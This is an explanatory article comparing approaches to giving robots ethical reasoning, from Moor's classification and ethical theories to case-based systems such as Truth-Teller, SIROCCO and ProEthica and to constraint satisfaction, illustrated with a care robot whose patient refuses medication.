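# How to give robots ethical reasoning: case-based, constraint, logic, fuzzy and neural methods compared

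## What ethical reasoning in a robot means

A care robot brings an elderly woman her evening medicine and she refuses to take it. The robot can remind her again, come back in an hour, call a nurse or accept her refusal. Its engineers may have made sure that it brings the right pill and that its arm cannot hurt her, but those safeguards don't determine which of the four actions it should take.

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take ethics into account in their own decisions. It centers on the ethical reasoner, the part of a machine that judges whether an action is ethically acceptable or which of several actions is preferable. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces the field's name to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. The AAAI, a learned society for artificial intelligence, held a symposium on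 the subject in 2005. Researchers have since tried to build ethical reasoners from stored cases, constraints, several kinds of logic, fuzzy sets and neural networks.

In machine ethics, a program does some of the ethical reasoning at the moment of decision. People often confuse this with ethical design, where humans do all the reasoning before the machine is switched on. *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics* (Narayanan, 2023) describes ethical design as a method for building human values into systems, and cites guidelines from the engineering association IEEE on human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse.

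The care robot could fall on either side of this line. The magazine Yale Scientific uses a patient's refusal of medication as an example of a situation designers can foresee. If the robot does little and meets few kinds of situation, they can list them and program a response to each. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, calls this stage "operational morality". He uses "functional morality" for machines that assess and respond to moral challenges themselves, and he expects these to be needed once a machine has more options than its designers can work out beforehand. A refusal is harder to foresee when the patient is confused tonight but was lucid yesterday, her daughter has told the robot to insist and her nurse is not answering, and there are a great many combinations like this.

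### Moor's four kinds of agent

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the philosopher James Moor, classifies machines by how much ethics is involved in the way they work. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right amount, and an aircraft's warning system alerts the pilots when the ground is near.

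An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations, and finds a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had no sophisticated working example, so he pointed to Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act, and to an imagined system that would decide whom to help first after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina. The standard example of a full ethical agent is a normal adult human, who also makes ethical judgements but has consciousness, intentionality and free will as well.

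Moor recommended explicit agents as the target for research, since full agents might never exist and researchers who aimed only for implicit ones would be "content with too little". He did not think explicit agents had to be conscious. A chess program plays good chess without being conscious, provided it gets the right information about the game and processes it well.

A care robot whose dispenser physically cannot release two doses is an implicit ethical agent. A robot whose program represents the patient's right to refuse and the harm of a missed dose, and compares them, is an explicit one. The two might behave identically for months, so an observer cannot always tell them apart. Moor proposed testing an explicit agent by asking it for justifications and comparing them with those of good human decision-makers, which seems sensible because people often disagree about the decisions themselves.

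Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that Moor never defines "agent", and that one can doubt whether an autopilot is one. Researchers still use his classification. Tolmeijer and her colleagues' survey includes only systems that are explicitly sensitive to ethical variables in Moor's sense, and Czyszczoń (2025) has reassessed how useful the four types are to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

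### Ethical theories as things to compute

An explicit agent needs some standard of right action, and moral philosophers offer several. These standards differ a good deal in what they would require of a programmer.

Consequentialists judge an action by its results. On the most familiar version, utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A program would have to list the available actions, forecast the possible outcomes of each, put a value on every outcome and choose the action *a* with the highest expected total:

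Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the robot does *a*, and U(*o*) is the total well-being of everyone affected. Forecasting appeals to robot builders. An article on the robotics site Robohub, *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, describes a robot that uses an internal simulation to estimate what its actions would lead to, and its author thinks a robot with duties or virtues would be much harder to build. U is harder to specify. In the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, a programmer can count survivors. For a missed pill, she needs a common scale for health, annoyance and dignity, and as Tolmeijer and colleagues note, a different measure can give a different answer. There is also no obvious point at which to stop counting consequences. Allen,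 Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, warn that the "essentially limitless consequences" of any action may make such principles impossible to compute effectively.

Deontologists judge an action by whether it accords with rules or duties. A program that takes this approach checks a description of the action against a list of rules. The check may be quick, but writing the rules is slow because every exception makes a rule longer and rules can conflict. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Moor observes that a robot applying it thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, or block its owner's plans because they carry some risk. Many deontologists also care about intention. In an example from Tolmeijer and colleagues, John means to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and tells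 her the truth. A follower of Kant will still call his action wrong, but a program that checks only outward behaviour would accept it.

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that duties are prima facie, meaning that each one holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the situation. Medical ethics works largely in these terms, with duties such as respecting the patient's autonomy, doing her good and not doing her harm. A program using this approach would need a measure of how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and a way of deciding which duty prevails. Ross gave no formula for that decision. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who applied this approach to the refusal of medication, had a program learn how to make the decision from examples.

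Engineers make a similar distinction between hard constraints, which a program must never violate, and soft ones, which it may violate with a penalty or when something ranked higher requires it. Allen, Wallach and Smit match hard constraints to absolute duties and soft constraints to prima facie ones. The choice between them matters most in a dilemma, where every available action violates a duty or causes harm. Narayanan's example is a driverless car that cannot brake in time and must either hit a cyclist or swerve onto the pavement and hit a mother and child. If "never hit a person" is a hard constraint, the program has no permitted action to return.

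Virtue ethicists start from the agent's character and define a good action as one that a kind, honest or courageous person would characteristically do. A program that reasoned this way would need a model of such a person and a measure of each virtue. It is hard to say what either would look like, or what it would mean for a machine to have a character. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that researchers have seldom tried this approach.

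Particularists doubt that moral judgement depends on general principles, because a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that a care robot is reminding a patient to take a pill for the third time counts for the reminder if she is forgetful, but against it if she has already made up her mind. A particularist program would have to consider the whole situation and work out each time which features matter and whether they count for or against the act. No one can train it on every possible case, so it would have to extrapolate from some cases to others without generalising, which is a strange requirement for a program. Systems that compare a new case with stored ones, and some neural networks, come closest to this kind of reasoning.

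### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

After choosing an ethical theory, designers must still decide how to get its content into the machine. The usual terms for the options come from *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). In a top-down design, people translate existing ethical knowledge, such as a theory or a professional code, into a program. In a bottom-up design, the machine acquires its standards through learning or simulated evolution, from labelled examples or from rewards for good behaviour. A hybrid design combines the two.

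A top-down designer might give the care robot a rule that it must accept a competent adult's refusal unless missing the dose would endanger her. A bottom-up designer might ask nurses to label several hundred past refusals "accept" or "call someone" and train a program on the labeled cases. A hybrid designer could specify the relevant duties and have the program learn how much weight to give each from the nurses' cases.

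Top-down systems are more predictable, and people can read their rules. But words like "competent" and "endanger" rely on a lot of human knowledge, which the programmer has to spell out and may get wrong. Bottom-up systems don't need this knowledge spelled out, but they may learn the wrong rule from their examples or make mistakes on cases unlike any of them. They also still depend on human judgement, since people choose and label the examples.

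Colin Allen, in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that human moral agency is a hybrid whose parts often run at different speeds. People can ask only some questions before they act, and afterwards they review what happened in the hope of doing better next time. He thought machines with an equally sophisticated hybrid architecture were still a long way off.

Many top-down systems, especially those written in logic, also make the closed-world assumption, which causes trouble in ethics. They treat anything they cannot prove from their stored facts as false. People read a railway timetable this way. If it lists no train at 3:15, they conclude that there isn't one. Suppose the care robot's program contains the rule "give the medicine unless the patient is allergic to it". If the program cannot prove that she is allergic, it concludes that she is not, even if the hospital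 forgot to send her records.

The assumption is harmless when the stored facts are complete, which is why Narayanan equates it, a little loosely, with full observability of the world. A robot in someone's home rarely has complete facts. The programmer can limit the damage by reversing the rule, so that the robot gives the medicine only if it has an explicit record that the patient has no allergy. When that information is missing, the robot then withholds the dose instead of giving one that could be dangerous. For some drugs, withholding a dose is the worse mistake, so choosing the default is an ethical choice, which a programmer can make without noticing. Likewise, a program that allows any action it cannot prove is forbidden will behave very differently in unfamiliar situations from one that must first prove an action is permitted.

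### Where the ethical reasoner sits

A robot's control system turns sensor readings into movement, and the designer must decide how to connect the ethical reasoner to it. Narayanan distinguishes three ways to do this.

With zero coupling, the reasoner receives information about what the robot senses and does and produces an ethical commentary, but it cannot change the robot's behaviour. Engineers could use the commentary offline to evaluate the robot's record. With parallel coupling, the reasoner works alongside the control system, and the robot acts on some combination of their outputs. With serial coupling, the reasoner takes the control system's proposed action as one of its inputs, and the robot acts only if the reasoner approves.

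Each arrangement has a different weakness. A commentator does not protect anyone at the time, though it is an easy and safe way to test a reasoner's judgements. A partner needs a rule for combining outputs, and a badly chosen rule could let a strong preference in the control system outweigh an ethical objection. A gatekeeper gives the firmest guarantee in theory, but it must always return an answer, and do so quickly. If it approves nothing, the robot stands still, which could leave a collapsed patient without help.

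Narayanan also extends the driving automation scale, which runs from level 0 (the human does everything) to level 5 (no human involvement). At his level 6, a fully automated machine judges when it is right to act on its own and hands control back to people when it is morally undecided. At level 7, it settles those cases itself. Level 6 requires a person who is available and has time to respond, though it looks like the more cautious goal.

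No way of coupling an ethical reasoner to a robot can make up for poor perception. In May 2016 a Tesla on autopilot in Williston, Florida, crashed into a tractor-trailer because the system did not distinguish the trailer's white side from the bright sky. Narayanan asks whether such crashes happened because the cars had no ethical component. This one surely did not, because an ethical reasoner using the same camera data would also have classified the road as clear and let the car drive on.

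### The dispute over building them at all

That crash supports the critics of machine ethics, because the remedy is better engineering. Allen, Wallach and Smit argue the other side. They note that industrial robots operated only around trained workers, whereas service robots operate around everyone. Hundreds of engineers in separate teams contribute to a complex machine, and perhaps none of them fully understands how the whole will react to something new. The machine therefore needs some ability of its own to assess its options. They insist that this goes beyond product safety. A system that does harm in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but it still hurts someone.

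Advocates add other reasons. A robot that can reason about ethics might win public trust, or be able to refuse a criminal's orders. It might also be more impartial than people. Moor thought a machine might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more fairly than the officials did. And programming an ethical theory might show where the theory is vague.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the whole list. They write that lawn mowers and lifts can injure people too, and that the solution has always been a guard, a sensor or a limit on where people use the machine. They would handle unpredictability the same way. No one can predict the next move of the program AlphaGo, but this doesn't matter because it only plays Go. If the aim is to stop robots hurting people, they argue, engineers should call the result a safe robot, because calling it "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about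 them.

Their best point, I̶n̶ effect, is a distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role.

A therapy dog in a care home is in morally charged situations all day. Its trainers make it safe and reliable, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and flags signs of a heart attack, is used where lives are at stake, but the human operator makes the decision and is responsible for it. Robots will certainly enter hospitals and homes, but that does not mean people must give them moral roles there.

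Wallach expected medical decision-support systems to become autonomous decision-makers in practice, whatever their official status. He noted that doctors may come to rely on a machine's advice, and may hesitate to overrule it when a lawyer could later retrieve the record. If he is right, requiring a person's final approval is not enough to keep a human in charge.

The critics' own examples also support their case less than they intend. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe an elderly man who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do. The example does show this, but the robot will still either fetch the wine or not, and a guard or sensor can't determine which it should do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have to say that the manufacturer or the owner decides in advance, perhaps by having the robot fetch whatever its owner asks for. That is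 a reasonable answer and respects the man's autonomy, but whoever chooses it is still answering an ethical question.

Each side is partly right about the remaining reasons. The critics see a tension between asking the public to trust machines and arguing that they need ethical reasoning because they are unpredictable, and the advocates do need to explain this. The critics also object that calling a machine a better moral reasoner than people requires a standard of moral truth, which philosophers have not agreed on, and that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Moor partly agrees. He separates whether a robot is competent to decide from whether people should let it, and remarks that a person may reasonably want to choose her own dinner even if a robot would choose well. The critics are less convincing on whether building ethical machines helps people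 understand ethics. They say that emotion and circumstance shape human moral judgement, so programming ethical theories reveals little about it. But part of the original hope was to learn about the theories themselves, which this objection does not address.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins end by calling for a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study the issues. Two years later, Tolmeijer and colleagues responded to a related proposal that machines should not act autonomously where people disagree about what is right. They argue that not acting also has a moral dimension, and that a ban would forgo benefits such as the prevention of accidents that driverless cars might bring. This is a stronger objection to keeping machines switched off than to van Wynsberghe and Robbins's position, because they accept robots in hospitals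 and on roads as long as nobody gives them moral roles.

Narayanan's cyclist is a harder case for the critics than the wine. The car has detected everyone involved, and there is no time to hand control back to the driver. Better brakes and sensors would make the situation rarer, but they wouldn't determine what the car should do in it. The critics could reply that the manufacturer should choose the car's response in advance, such as braking and staying in its lane, and take responsibility for it. That would replace machine ethics with ethical design, which can work as long as designers can list the cases that matter.

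## Case-based reasoning in Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

In case-based reasoning, a machine compares new situations with ones that people have already decided, so its designers don't need to list every situation it will meet. Someone describes the new case in a fixed format, and the program retrieves similar stored cases, compares them with the new one in detail and reuses the earlier decisions. Many such programs then store the new case and its outcome.

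For the care robot whose patient refuses her medicine, the store might hold nurses' decisions about earlier refusals. A simple program would score each stored case *c* against the new case *n*, feature by feature:

similarity(*n*, *c*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ(*n*, *c*) / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if the two cases agree on feature *i* and 0 if they don't, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that feature. Suppose the woman is confused tonight, missing the dose would do her little harm, and her daughter has told the robot to insist. In one stored case the patient was lucid, missing the dose would also have done little harm, and a relative insisted. The nurse accepted the refusal. In another the patient was confused, the dose was vital and a relative insisted, and the nurse called a doctor. Each agrees with tonight's case on two of the three features, so they tie if the weights are equal, and the designer makes a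 large part of the ethical decision by setting the weights. If she doubles the weight on confusion, the second case wins by 0.75 to 0.5 and the robot calls a doctor. If she doubles the weight on harm instead, the first case wins by the same margin and the robot accepts the refusal.

Case-based reasoning resembles casuistry, an old tradition in moral philosophy of arguing from cases. A casuist starts from paradigm cases, where the right answer is clear, and asks how closely a disputed case resembles them. According to the dissertation *Cases and Judgments in Ethical Reasoning* (1992), modern casuists were prominent critics of settling practical questions by deduction from a theory. They wanted more attention to detail and more flexibility in applying rules.

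McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, drew on a procedure by the ethicist Carson Strong. The reasoner first identifies the relevant principles and professional duties, the available actions, and the morally important ways cases of this type can differ. For each action, she then finds a paradigm case, real or invented, in which that action would be justified. Finally, she decides which paradigm is closest to the present case. In the pill example, a healthy adult declining a vitamin would be a paradigm for accepting the refusal, and a delirious patient pushing away her heart medicine would be one for calling a doctor.

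### Comparing two dilemmas in Truth-Teller

Truth-Teller, which Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built at the University of Pittsburgh, only compares cases. The user gives it two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, and it produces a short essay on their similarities and differences.

In one of McLaren and Ashley's examples, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

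The program cannot read these stories, so a person must first turn each one into a network that records who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else would be affected, what the truth-teller could do and which reasons support each action. The coder picks the relationships between the people from about 80 types, such as family or commercial ties. Every reason falls under fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm, four general headings that McLaren and Ashley based on Sissela Bok's book about lying. Some dilemmas include a third option besides telling the truth and not telling it. For example, Rick, whose father is having an affair, could speak to his father before deciding whether to tell his mother.

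The program starts by aligning the two networks. It pairs Victor's option of telling the truth with Terry's. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and Terry has a reason to enforce the rules of the game. These reasons differ, but both fall under fairness, so the program matches them at that level. Terry also has a reason to set the children an example of honesty. Victor has no corresponding reason, so the program marks this one as a distinction.

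Next it labels each reason. Victor's reason to disclose his inexperience is altruistic because it benefits the client, and principled because the coder linked it to an ethical principle about professionals on whom others depend. It rates high on trust and duty because Victor is the client's lawyer. Its criticality is average because the story mentions no grave consequences. Terry's reason to enforce the rules gets the same labels, except that trust and duty are average between a coach and the players on other teams.

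These labels let the program rank reasons. One reason is stronger than another if it has higher criticality, or if it is ahead on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and behind on none. Victor's fairness reason therefore outranks Terry's. The rule leaves many pairs unranked, for example when both reasons have the same criticality but one involves more trust and the other more altruism. That seems right for a program meant to avoid false precision, but it would be awkward for one that had to choose.

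The program then classifies the comparison as one of five kinds. The two dilemmas may share reasons on both sides, on one side only, or not at all. They may also both have critical consequences, or differ so much in this respect that comparing them makes little sense. Victor's and Terry's dilemmas share general reasons on both sides, fairness for telling the truth and benefit for keeping quiet, so the program starts with the similarities and then collects the differences that bear on honesty. In the last phase, it turns this material into sentences.

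The resulting text first states that the two men face similar dilemmas. It then gives an argument that Victor has the stronger case for telling the truth, because of the trust between him and his client. It also gives reasons for thinking Terry's case is stronger. He would be setting an example to children, the advantage of keeping quiet is probably small, and his reasons for honesty are all principled and altruistic, whereas Victor partly hopes to win goodwill for later.

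The five categories let the program identify dilemmas that are hard to compare. In a second comparison, Josh meets a man he recognises as a murderer at large, who has killed two of his three former wives and wants to know where the third lives. When the program compares Josh with Victor, it reports that the dilemmas are hard to compare because a life depends on Josh's decision. It doesn't weigh which of the two has the better reason to be honest, whereas a program using the similarity formula above would have returned a number.

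### How ethicists marked the comparisons

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to mark the program's texts on a scale from 1 to 10, as they would mark short answers by undergraduates. The ethicists saw twenty comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases, mixed with two comparisons by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. The ethicists knew that some texts came from humans, but not which or how many. In a second experiment, they marked five comparisons of Victor's case with other cases as a set.

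| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The better of the two human texts scored highest. Two of the program's texts beat the other human text on all three measures, which McLaren and Ashley found encouraging. But two human texts are far too few to measure a gap, and the humans did not write about the same pairs as the program, as McLaren and Ashley point out. Strong, one of the five markers, was well qualified but perhaps not neutral, since his own procedure inspired the program. The scores are reasonable evidence that the program could produce a passable comparison, but they do not show that reading it would help anyone make a better decision.

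The ethicists' comments are more informative than their marks. Several complained that the program could not consider hypothetical changes to a dilemma, such as Victor bringing in an experienced colleague. They also doubted some of the abstract matches. One questioned why the program linked professional status with financial gain merely because both produce a benefit. The hierarchy has only four top-level headings, so many dilemmas will match at some level, and the match may mean very little.

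### SIROCCO and the meaning of principles

Truth-Teller needs someone to choose the two cases, but McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, finds cases itself. McLaren and Ashley (1999) introduced it in *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* as a "System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes". It is meant to help engineers and students analyse new cases in engineering ethics.

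The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a code of ethics and a Board of Ethical Review, which applies the code to particular cases and publishes its opinions. The code requires engineers to hold public safety paramount and to act as faithful agents of their clients. It is hard to deduce what to do from such principles. For example, an engineer who finds a hairline crack in a beam cannot tell from the word "paramount" whether she must report it over her client's objections.

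McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that the board's opinions fill this gap. An intensional definition states the conditions for falling under a term, which is difficult or impossible to do for principles like these. An extensional definition points to instances. When the board explains a decision, it often cites a principle and connects it with specific facts of the case, which McLaren calls operationalization. Over the years, these connections build up into a record of what each principle has meant in practice. He and his colleagues came to the idea by reading hundreds of opinions (*Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, 2000).

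Before SIROCCO can use an opinion, a person has to code it as a series of timed events in a restricted language. McLaren and Ashley also built a web tool to help different people code cases consistently. An invented example, much simpler than a real coding, gives an idea of how a retrieval works. The new case has five events:

1. The owner of a car park hires an engineer.
2. The engineer inspects the building.
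3. During the inspection she finds a danger to the public.
4. The owner then tells her to keep it confidential.
5. She says nothing to anyone.

Suppose two stored opinions share several of these events with the new case. In the first, an engineer finds cracks in a ferry's hull, the owner tells him to keep quiet, and he does. The board judges this unethical and links the duty of public safety to three facts in order: he found a danger, he was told not to report it, and he complied. In the second, an engineer inspects a client's factory and passes on what she learns to a competitor. The board links the duty of confidentiality to the fact that she disclosed a client's information without consent.

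A first search on the events would find both opinions, since each has an engineer, a client and an inspection. The program would then use the links between facts and principles to tell them apart. All three facts behind the safety principle have counterparts in the car park case, in the same order. The fact behind the confidentiality principle has no counterpart, because the car park engineer has disclosed nothing. The program would therefore suggest the safety principle and the ferry opinion first. The order of events can also matter, because an engineer who agreed to confidentiality before anyone knew of a danger is in a different position from one who is told to keep the danger confidential after finding it.

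In 2003, McLaren tested the hypothesis that operationalized principles and cited cases help to predict which principles and past cases are relevant to a new case. He compared SIROCCO with a version of itself that lacked the operationalization information, and with a program that searched the full text of the opinions. SIROCCO did better than both. In the invented example, the version without operationalization information would match both opinions to the new case but could not identify which similarities had mattered to the board. A text search for "car park" and "concrete" could miss the ferry case altogether.

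The comparison with the stripped-down version is the stronger result, because the two programs differ only in the information McLaren was interested in. It supports his claim that experts' past explanations contain something useful about what a principle means. Beating a text search from 2003 matters less now, since current search methods can match passages that have few words in common. Even a program that retrieves the right principles doesn't apply them. In the car park case, the engineer's duty as a faithful agent to keep her client's secrets conflicts with her duty to protect the public, and she has to settle that conflict herself after the program shows her both principles.

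### Language models as coders

Coding cases by hand is slow and lets the coder influence the result. In Truth-Teller's comparison, Terry had an advantage partly because all his reasons for honesty were principled, while one of Victor's was not. But a person had decided which reasons to link to a principle. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) had a similar worry about MoralDM, their model of how people make moral decisions. They used a natural-language program to turn the texts of psychological experiments into formal descriptions, so that researchers had less opportunity to tailor the inputs.

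Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber of Drexel University now use large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, to code engineering ethics cases. Their system, ProEthica, builds on SIROCCO and works with the same board's opinions. In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) have the model extract nine kinds of component from a case: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. An ontology, a formal set of definitions of concepts and their relations, limits what the model may put under each heading.

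ProEthica was demonstrated on an opinion about an engineer who used AI to write a report and prepare a design. The model goes through the text three times, and a person checks the results after each pass. The first pass extracted 49 roles, states and resources. The second extracted 74 principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities, and the third added ten actions and events, with 18 temporal and causal links between them. The user edited five definitions, approved three new classes and adjusted one causal chain. ProEthica then identified two tensions between principles and two conflicts between obligations, listed five things the engineer could have done instead, such as hiring a specialist, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

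A person still has to check the labels. One of the actions in the demonstration is "Uses AI without verification", but in NSPE's account of the case, the engineer thoroughly reviewed the AI's draft report, checked key facts against journal articles and ran searches to make sure the wording was original. The label could at most describe the design work. If the user applied it to the whole case, a search for precedents about unverified work would start from a false description. Users can also easily overlook one bad label among more than 130 items, so coding a case now partly consists of proofreading.

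The demonstration is also limited because the opinion that the model processed contained the board's own analysis and conclusions as well as the facts. It is easier to find a conflict of obligations in a text where experts have discussed the ethics than in an engineer's plain account of what happened at work. Rauch and Weber reasonably want such finished opinions for validation and to build up the store of precedents, but they leave an interface for users' own scenarios to future work.

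The evidence on ProEthica's performance is recent and concerns retrieval. Rauch (2025), in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, reported that early tests showed better agreement with professional standards than a language model achieved alone, but gave no figures. The 2026 demonstration contains no evaluation. Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, a chapter dated next year, tested on 119 cases whether the program could recover the precedents that the board had cited in each. It recovered them at three to eight times the rate of random selection. It also did better than a method that converts whole sections of an opinion into strings of numbers and compares those, which is harder to beat than a word search. Because ProEthica compares each of the nine components separately,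 a user can see whether two cases are similar in their principles, their roles or something else.

The significance of a three- to eightfold improvement depends on the length of the list. If the program offered ten of the other 118 cases, a random list would include any given precedent about 8% of the time, and the improvement would raise this to between 25% and 68%. With a list of five, the figures would be half as large. The board's citations are also an imperfect standard, since its members may have overlooked a relevant opinion that the program finds. Still, this is a real test against decisions that experts made for their own purposes. A retrieval test cannot show whether ProEthica's analyses are sound or whether ethics committees decide better with them. In 2025 Rauch was still planning comparisons with expert annotations and pilot studies with practitioners.

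### Could such a program decide?

Narayanan concludes that systems of this kind support people's decisions and do not make decisions for a machine. This is true of Truth-Teller, SIROCCO and ProEthica. Truth-Teller's essay contains no verdict on whether Victor should tell his client. SIROCCO returns material to read, and Rauch writes that it and ProEthica were both built to assist people.

It is less clear that the method requires this. McLaren opens his later chapter, *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), by asking how machines could support people in ethical reasoning "or even more significantly replace" them. Strong's procedure ends by identifying the closest paradigm, and each paradigm justifies one action, so a program that completed the procedure could return that action. The board's opinions include verdicts, so SIROCCO could in principle adopt the verdict of the best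 match. *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment* (Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues, 2025) goes a little way in this direction. It deals with military triage, where medics decide whom to treat first, and uses professional guidelines as the standard and analogous past decisions to represent justified departures from it.

The restriction to advice is therefore largely the builders' choice, but they had good reasons for it, and most of these would apply more strongly to a robot. The first is that the system needs a description of the case. An engineer can tell SIROCCO that she found a danger to the public, but a care robot would have to work out from speech and video that its patient is confused. If it gets this wrong, it will retrieve the wrong precedents with no sign of the error. Language models can help with text, but ProEthica's user still has to correct them, and a robot at a bedside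 would have nobody to correct them.

Missing precedents are another problem. A program that looks for the nearest case will always find one, even if no stored case is similar. The designer can set a minimum similarity below which the program draws no conclusion, much as Truth-Teller does not weigh Victor against Josh. An advisory program can then report that it has found nothing, but a robot needs a default action, which someone has to choose in advance. Designers could also fill gaps with invented paradigms, as Strong allows, but they would then have to predict situations, which they hoped the stored cases would make unnecessary.

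Precedents can also conflict, sometimes because they are old. NSPE warns on its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* page that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, because its code, the law and regulations have changed since, and it expects to keep revising the code. A case database therefore needs to record each case's date and the version of the code the board applied. Otherwise a program may match a new case closely to an old one and return a verdict that the board would now reject.

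Dates don't help when two current decisions conflict. A person given both decisions can look for a relevant difference between them or conclude that one was a mistake. A robot needs a rule for choosing, such as following the most similar case or the majority of similar cases, and every such rule depends on how similarity is measured. Designers could instead have a program learn general principles from the cases, as the Andersons did, or train a neural network to judge similarity. Either way, the robot no longer simply follows what people decided in a particular earlier case.

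A care robot could also act on precedent only when the close cases agree, and call a nurse when they conflict or there are none. It would handle routine refusals itself, and people would decide the rest. Case-based reasoning seems able to provide this modest autonomy, as long as the robot describes the case correctly and the nurse answers.

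## Constraint satisfaction in Mackworth's robots and Arkin's ethical governor

Designers who lack enough precedents can instead list the conditions that an acceptable action must meet and have a program search for an action that meets them all. Computer scientists call this constraint satisfaction. A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints that specify which combinations of values are allowed. In a Sudoku puzzle, the variables are the squares, each domain is the digits 1 to 9, and the constraints are that no digit may occur twice in a row, column or block.

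Suppose the care robot's patient refuses her pill at eight in the evening and the robot has to plan what to do next. There are two variables: the hour *N* at which it phones the nurse, and the hour *R* at which it offers the pill again. Each can be 8, 9, 10 or 11. The designers have supplied four constraints:

- The nurse takes no calls before nine (*N* ≥ 9).
- The robot must speak to the nurse before it offers the pill again (*N* < *R*).
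- The patient has asked for peace until nine (*R* ≥ 9).
- She must take the pill by ten (*R* ≤ 10).

The program can solve this by elimination. The nurse's hours rule out 8 for *N*. The patient's request rules out 8 for *R*, and the deadline rules out 11. That leaves 9 and 10 for *R*, but 9 would require a call to the nurse before nine, so *R* must be 10. *N* must then be 9. The robot phones the nurse at nine and offers the pill at ten. In larger problems, elimination usually leaves several values for each variable, so the program still has to try combinations, but far fewer of them.

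Now suppose the patient goes to bed at half past nine and has asked the robot not to wake her, which adds the constraint *R* ≤ 9. This removes the only value left for *R*, so the problem has no solution. If all the constraints are hard, the program can only report that nothing is acceptable.

One fix is to make some constraints soft and rank them. The nurse's hours remain a hard constraint because the robot can't change them. The program goes down the ranking and at each step keeps only the options that satisfy the constraint, unless that would leave none. If the order is the deadline, consulting the nurse, sleep, and peace until 9, the deadline leaves 8, 9 and 10, and consulting the nurse leaves only 10, so the robot wakes the patient then. If the designers rank sleep above consulting the nurse, the robot offers the pill at 9 without consulting her.

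The other repair is to give each soft constraint a weight and choose the option *x* with the lowest total cost:

cost(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if the option violates constraint *i* and 0 if it doesn't, though designers can also use a scale of how serious the violation is. With weights of 10 for the deadline, 4 for the nurse, 3 for sleep and 2 for peace until nine, the costs are as follows.

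| Second offer | Violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | nurse, peace until nine | 6 |
| 9 p.m. | nurse | 4 |
| 10 p.m. | sleep | 3 |
| 11 p.m. | deadline, sleep | 13 |

The robot again wakes her at ten. If her husband sleeps in the same room and the designers add a constraint with a weight of 2 against waking him, the total penalty for ten o'clock rises to 5, and the robot wakes her at nine instead. If they put the same constraint at the bottom of the ranking, the robot still wakes her at ten, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh a greater one. Choosing between weights and a ranking therefore means taking a position on whether small wrongs add up.

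### Constraints that hold over time

The plan for the evening could easily go wrong in a real bedroom, where the nurse may not answer and the patient may wander off to the kitchen. Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who helped to develop constraint satisfaction in the 1970s, has written about this difficulty. His *Agents, Bodies, Constraints, Dynamics, and Evolution* (2009) lists the assumptions behind the early planning robots: a single agent acts in a world without chance, can observe everything, makes the closed-world assumption and has a perfect model of its own actions. Such a robot needs to look at the world only once before carrying out its plan. Sudoku fits these assumptions, but soccer doesn't, because a player can't see what is happening behind him and has to revise his plans constantly.

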